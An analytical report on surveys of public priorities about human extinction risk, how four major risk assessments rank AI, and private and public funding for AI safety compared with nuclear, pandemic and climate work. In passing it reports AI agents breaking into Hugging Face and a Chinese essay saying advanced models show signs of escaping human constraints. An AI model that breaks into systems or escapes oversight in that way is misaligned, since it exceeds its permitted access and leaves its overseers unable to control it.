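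Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standards preventing extinction should not be the highest priority. Most advocates of working on extinction would consider a 5% chance more than enough, since it means 400 million expected deaths.

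Americans answered differently when they were asked about extinction risk on its own. In the first survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority". They wanted society to spend a median of 11% of global income on reducing it, and guessed that society was spending 2%. In a later survey, 251 other Americans ranked it against seven ordinary issues. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's rankings varied.

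| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Improving health care | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

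Extinction came sixth, but people disagreed about it more than about anything else on the list. The spread of its rankings was 2.73, compared with about 2.3 if people had ranked it at random. This means that many people put it near the top and many others near the bottom, so few held the lukewarm view that the average suggests. Someone campaigning on extinction would find a sizeable group of supporters and a larger group who rank almost everything else above it.

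Two experiments tried to change these priorities. In one, 1,000 Americans said how likely a risk of human extinction would have to be before preventing it should become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half.

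But the two groups had similar priorities. Participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five current issues, such as health care and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction). The group that had thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference that was not statistically significant.

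In the other experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught expected-value reasoning to about half of 568 Americans. The lesson took 10 to 15 minutes and used examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Participants who took it were then told to use the method in their remaining answers. The median threshold was 20% in this group and 22% among people who had no lesson, and the two groups' priorities were almost identical, at −0.69 and −0.68.

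The lesson did lower people's estimates of the chance of extinction. The median was 5% among those who took the lesson and 12% among those who didn't. Perhaps people who had just practised estimating probabilities thought harder about this one. Their priorities didn't fall along with their estimates. For these participants at least, how likely extinction seemed was largely separate from how much they wanted society to spend on preventing it.

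Coleman and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt their conclusion that priorities may be relatively fixed. The untreated group averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other, although both used the same scale and recruited Americans from the same website two months apart. That gap is far larger than the effect of either lesson. All participants in the higher-scoring experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, while those in the other had only estimated probabilities. Priorities may therefore be quite easy to change by altering what people have just been thinking about, but hard to change by improving their reasoning. If so, priorities would shift most just after a vivid warning and might soon return to normal.

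Neither experiment gave participants new reasons to think extinction likely, so neither tested the effect of a warning. One lowered the threshold and the other taught a method. Someone whose estimate rose from 5% to 50% might well change priorities, although the responses of voters in The Argument's poll who already thought extinction likely give little reason to expect this. The samples also came from online panels, and the surveys in particular were small.

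People can also have good reasons for putting health care first. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some may believe society could reduce the risk in principle but doubt that anyone knows how, or may care more about present suffering than about the future. A taxpayer who thinks a billion dollars would certainly build hospitals but probably achieve nothing against extinction is comparing the options much as an economist would.

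Beliefs about how the world will end may also matter. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues studied these beliefs among Americans and Canadians, including how soon they expect the end, whether they think humans or God will cause it, how much control they feel they have, and whether they expect the outcome to be good or bad. People who thought humans would cause it tended to see global risks as more serious, and to be more willing to take drastic action, than people who thought God would. These were correlations, so they don't show that changing someone's beliefs would change what they were willing to do.

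Many Americans expect the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation. In YouGov's September 2025 survey, 14% expected it in their lifetime and another 32% expected it later. Two-thirds of Republicans gave one of those answers, compared with a third of Democrats. When thinking about the end of the world, 17% felt mainly scared, 9% mainly excited, 22% both equally and 52% neither. Some people who tell pollsters that humanity will probably end may therefore not see this as a problem for governments to solve, and an extinction warning that raised their estimate would give them no new reason to act.

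## How governments and funders rank the same risks

Unlike voters, officials and experts who publish a ranking of risks usually explain how they made it. Four prominent assessments rank AI very differently, largely because they measure different things.

The World Economic Forum asked 1,105 people from business, universities, governments and civil society to score the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7 for *The Global Risks Report 2026*. The British government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on July 14, 2026, covers emergencies that could hit Britain. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains how officials place each emergency on a grid of likelihood and impact.

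The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, did much of that work in Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. The fourth assessment is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the setting in January.

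| | World Economic Forum | UK government | Willis and colleagues | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Survey of perceived severity | Likelihood and impact on Britain | Review of evidence, with no ranking | Judgment of an expert board |
| Period | 2 and 10 years | 2 years for malicious acts, 5 for the rest | 30 years | None |
| AI | 30th over 2 years, 5th over 10 | Long-term risk, off the grid | Likelihood "deeply uncertain" | One of four main threats |
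| Nuclear war | 28th and 20th, grouped with other weapons and hazards | Miscalculation between other countries: 1–5%, significant impact | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | One of four main threats |
| Pandemics | 27th and 22nd | 5–25%, catastrophic impact | Natural ones becoming more likely | Part of the biological threat |
| Climate change | Extreme weather 4th and 1st | Long-term risk, off the grid | Under 1% chance of warming above 4°C | One of four main threats |
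| Human extinction | Not scored | Not scored | Considered | Raised for "mirror life", not for AI |

### Why the lists disagree

AI can move from near the bottom of a risk ranking to near the top depending only on the period the ranking covers. In the World Economic Forum's survey, it ranked 25 places higher over ten years than over two, the largest rise of any risk. The report suggests that respondents saw AI's dangers as distant, or counted them under other risks such as disinformation and war. But when respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, with 4% of the answers. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's place in a list of first choices while hardly changing its average score.

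A risk's rank also depends on how the survey divides up the risks. Climate change affects several of the World Economic Forum's categories, and half of the ten-year top ten are environmental. Nuclear war is split between a category for weapons and one for armed conflict, which ranked 5th over two years and 12th over ten. AI has a single category, which covers everything from lost jobs to military accidents. The report calls a loss of control to AI "the ultimate threat to societies", but respondents did not score it separately. AI's 5th place therefore does not show that they feared extinction.

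The British grid covers sudden emergencies. Officials assess AI and climate change separately because they expect both to do damage gradually, although a loss of control over AI could be sudden. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the science department keeps an AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. The public can't see how officials rank those scenarios against a pandemic.

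The risk grid is poorly suited to ranking extinction. Its planners assess the worst plausible version of each event after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". A national power cut already gets the highest impact score, so a disaster that killed everyone in Britain could not score higher.

Officials also revise the register after things go wrong. For the 2026 edition, they drew on the 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal and added a risk of digital failure after the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. This keeps the register close to the evidence, but officials will tend to recognise unprecedented dangers late. The 2026 edition came out a week before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

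Willis and colleagues addressed the lack of precedents more directly, reporting little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe and little rigorous modelling. They recommended that governments make detailed plans for dangers with adequate evidence and fund research on the others. That is sensible for asteroids, whose craters and orbits scientists can study, but people who fear superintelligence would say that adequate evidence may come too late. Willis and colleagues listed a pause in AI development among the possible precautions. They marked recovery from an AI catastrophe "not applicable" because nobody knows what such a catastrophe would look like.

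Assessments of extinction risk can differ from assessments of other catastrophic risks. Willis and colleagues thought that the ecological damage from a nuclear war could end humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such a war is unlikely to do so directly, and they know of no credible way a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself. They regard losing control of a superhuman AI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, though experts dispute how likely it is. Someone who accepts their review could rank AI first among extinction risks and pandemics first among emergencies for the next five years.

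The Doomsday Clock moved from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board that sets the clock gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much AI contributed to the change. Its concerns about AI are disinformation, new pathogens and military use. Neither the main statement nor its longer section on AI, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), describes a superintelligence that takes control. The statement's most extreme biological warning is about mirror life, synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the defences of every living thing.

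### Whether the rankings follow stories

The World Economic Forum's ranking records perceptions, so it should respond most to the news. Conflict through tariffs, sanctions and other economic weapons rose eight places to first in the two-year ranking, after a year of trade disputes. Every environmental risk got a lower two-year severity score than the year before, although the physical evidence did not improve over that time. The Bulletin reported record highs for carbon dioxide and sea level.

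Since these are scores and not ranks, the fall is some evidence of crowding out among leaders, though the survey does not follow the same people from year to year. AI is an unlikely cause, since it rose only one place in the ten-year ranking and stayed near the bottom of the two-year ranking. Trade conflict and economic worries are more likely causes.

The American law is evidence that governments can address the risk of extinction without widespread public alarm. Congress passed it in December 2022, months before the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. It required officials to study the danger but did not restrict anyone who might cause it.

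### Who pays for work on AI safety

Foundations have increased their spending on AI safety much faster than these rankings suggest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, gives estimates for the main private funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
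| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Eight others | About $32 million | About $238 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The real increase is probably smaller. Some funders give through others, so the totals include some money twice. Coefficient Giving's billion dollars is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The OpenAI Foundation had not yet published a list of the safety grants it said it was finalising in June.

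Most of this money comes from people who had worried about AI for years. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from summer 2026, noted that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly worried about it. That edition already predicted that Coefficient Giving would more than double its donations, so Jacob Coxon's resignation in September can't have caused the increase.

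The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so the famous warnings of 2023 brought no lasting increase. In 2026 its main round recommended $63 million, but only because Dustin Moskovitz, who also finances Coefficient Giving, joined the fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn's share was $34.1 million, about what the fund had recommended the year before. He has also promised money through other channels, so his total giving may have grown.

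Donors may also be giving more because they are richer. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the organisation now called Macroscopic all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the company's value has since risen enormously. If that explains much of the growth in giving, wealth from the AI boom is funding work on AI's dangers, and donors need not have changed their priorities in response to a new story or new evidence.

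### MacArthur's exit from nuclear grants

In July 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced that it would leave the field. Nuclear giving shrank as AI giving grew, which looks like a clear example of crowding out.

The dates don't fit that explanation well. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question written for forecasters, lists yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map. Giving rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Most of the fall came before MacArthur's announcement, and all of it came before ChatGPT was released. Some of the fall may only be apparent, if the database recorded multi-year grants in the year they were awarded.

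Outside evaluators doubted that MacArthur's nuclear programme could reach its main goal, which was to limit the materials countries can use to make nuclear weapons. This gave the foundation a reason to leave the nuclear field that was unrelated to AI, but people in the field still complained that it never properly explained its decision.

Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported that the largest share of the final grants at that point, $9.2 million, supported continued dialogue on nuclear issues. Recipients included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Other grants went to groups working on nuclear matters connected with climate policy.

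MacArthur later turned to AI, joining nine other foundations in November 2023 in pledging money for work on AI's present harms. But it had decided to leave the nuclear field two years earlier, and the pledge supported the side of the debate that mostly thinks extinction gets too much attention. MacArthur probably withdrew its nuclear funding first and became interested in AI separately. Proving otherwise would require internal budgets that trace the same dollars from one programme to the other.

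Some funders concerned about AI have helped fill the gap in nuclear funding. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge had joined the Carnegie Corporation of New York in a new fund for nuclear research. Carnegie calls itself the largest remaining private funder in the field, with more than $160 million in grants over four decades. One of its programme officers argued that advanced technologies make nuclear conflict more likely, so concern about AI can also be a reason to spend on nuclear risk. Carnegie later listed the first awards, including $680,000 to the Atlantic Council, and planned another call for proposals in 2026.

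Still, the fund's $10.2 million over two years replaces less than a tenth of the annual giving lost between 2018 and 2021. Donors who say they care about every catastrophic risk could have replaced much more of it. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimated that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in 2025 went to AI and 7% to biological risks. These donors had money to spare and put nearly all of it into areas other than nuclear work, though they did not take money away from that work.

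### Public budgets and company spending

Private giving is a small part of world spending on older dangers such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. In 2024 the US Congress provided about $2.6 billion to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, almost 100 times what philanthropists gave to nuclear work in 2021. It also provided about $3 billion for emergency medicines, vaccines and stockpiles. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed about $31 billion a year to prepare for pandemics.

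Spending on climate change is larger still. The Climate Policy Initiative counted $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023, though this includes solar farms and electric cars that people buy for commercial reasons. ClimateWorks estimated that donors gave between $9 billion and $16 billion that year to limit climate change.

Public spending on AI safety started far lower. Britain gave its AI taskforce £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed the new American AI safety institute up to $10 million the next year. Manifund lists a British fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, but that total includes money from companies and foundations as well as the government.

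AI safety therefore depends far more than the other fields on a few rich donors. A story that persuades one of them could move more money than one that persuades a million voters, and opinion polls would not detect the effect. Governments, by contrast, spend billions on nuclear policy but seldom pay outsiders to criticise their weapons plans, so losing a foundation's funding can do more damage than the spending totals suggest.

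Total spending on AI safety is tiny beside the investments of the largest technology companies. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, about $740 billion, is 400 times the private funding expected for AI safety. At that rate, the four companies spend about as much every 20 minutes as philanthropists gave to nuclear work in all of 2021.

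Not all of that investment is for AI, and companies also pay for safety research that these totals leave out. AI has not taken $740 billion from the fight against other dangers, since Amazon, for example, would not otherwise have spent its share on vaccines. But the comparison shows which stories about AI attract the most money. Investors are paying for products and profits, and the hope of cures and abundance helps persuade them to invest.

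### Fast growth from a low base

People who worry about AI can reply that funding should rise quickly when a society discovers a serious risk on which it spends nothing, whereas an established programme may already have much of what it needs. A threefold rise in AI safety funding would therefore not show that anyone had neglected pandemics.

This is a good reply to critics who cite only growth rates, but it gets weaker as the base rises. Private funders now give far more to AI safety than to nuclear risk, so it is more useful to compare what the next million dollars would achieve in each field. Someone who accepts Toby Ord's estimates, which make AI 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, could defend the gap, but someone who mainly wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths in the next few decades might not.

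Funding may also be growing faster than the number of organisations able to use it well. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving appealed for founders to start new AI safety groups, and offered the largest ones $200 million or more. A small nuclear research centre that has just lost its main donor might do more with an extra million, because it already has experts and plans. But new fields need new organisations, and a funder that waited for them to appear on their own might wait too long.

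### Extinction in the policy statements of 2026

Governments used much stronger language about AI in 2026, but their measures were not as strong. On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

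Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could lead ministers to spend more time on the subject. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. The speech put control of AI near the top of the government's agenda four months after officials had left AI off their grid of national emergencies. Both positions can be reasonable, since the grid covers only a few years, but civil servants base their plans on it.

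In China, an essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Officials can learn from a Qiushi essay which views are acceptable, but it does not bind companies. China's economic planning agency had also promised faster legislation and safety standards for AI. Those rules could become binding, and their content will show whether Chinese officials are acting on fear of extinction or on more familiar concerns such as fraud and political control.

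The ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bind companies, but only if Congress passed it. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again. The White House Accord, by contrast, is already signed but is voluntary.

Governments often talk about a danger before they legislate, so weak measures in 2026 don't prove that the statements were empty. A budget for inspectors or a legal power to stop a dangerous model would be much better evidence that a government had changed its priorities.

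### How to tell whether a story moved a budget

A rise in spending after a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it, because warnings often follow real events that could also raise spending. Coefficient Giving launched its appeal for founders on September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon's thread, but a foundation could hardly have designed such a programme overnight.

The events of that summer offer a way to separate the effects of stories from those of evidence. The Hugging Face break-in, revealed on July 21, was new evidence about what AI agents can do. Coxon's thread reached a vast audience in September but contained no new technical findings. Researchers could ask funders and ministries for dated budget drafts and the risk estimates behind them. If planned AI spending and estimates of the danger both rose between late July and early September, the evidence would be the more likely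 cause. If spending rose only after the thread and the estimates stayed the same, the story probably caused the increase. Some employees' public agreement with Coxon complicates the test, because it gave outsiders new information about opinion inside the companies.

To test whether AI spending crowds out other work, researchers would also need the same institutions' budgets for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A cut in those budgets would count as evidence only if it was deeper than at similar institutions that had not increased their AI spending, because governments also cut programmes during recessions and after elections.

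Funders could run a cleaner experiment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already asks a dozen part-time advisers to recommend grants. It could give all of them the same technical evidence, add a folder of vivid press coverage for a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone to estimate the dangers of AI, nuclear war and pandemics and divide a budget among them. Results from only a dozen people would be too noisy to trust, but several foundations could pool their advisers. The coverage would have changed priorities without changing beliefs if those who got the folder gave more to AI than the others did but rated its danger no higher.
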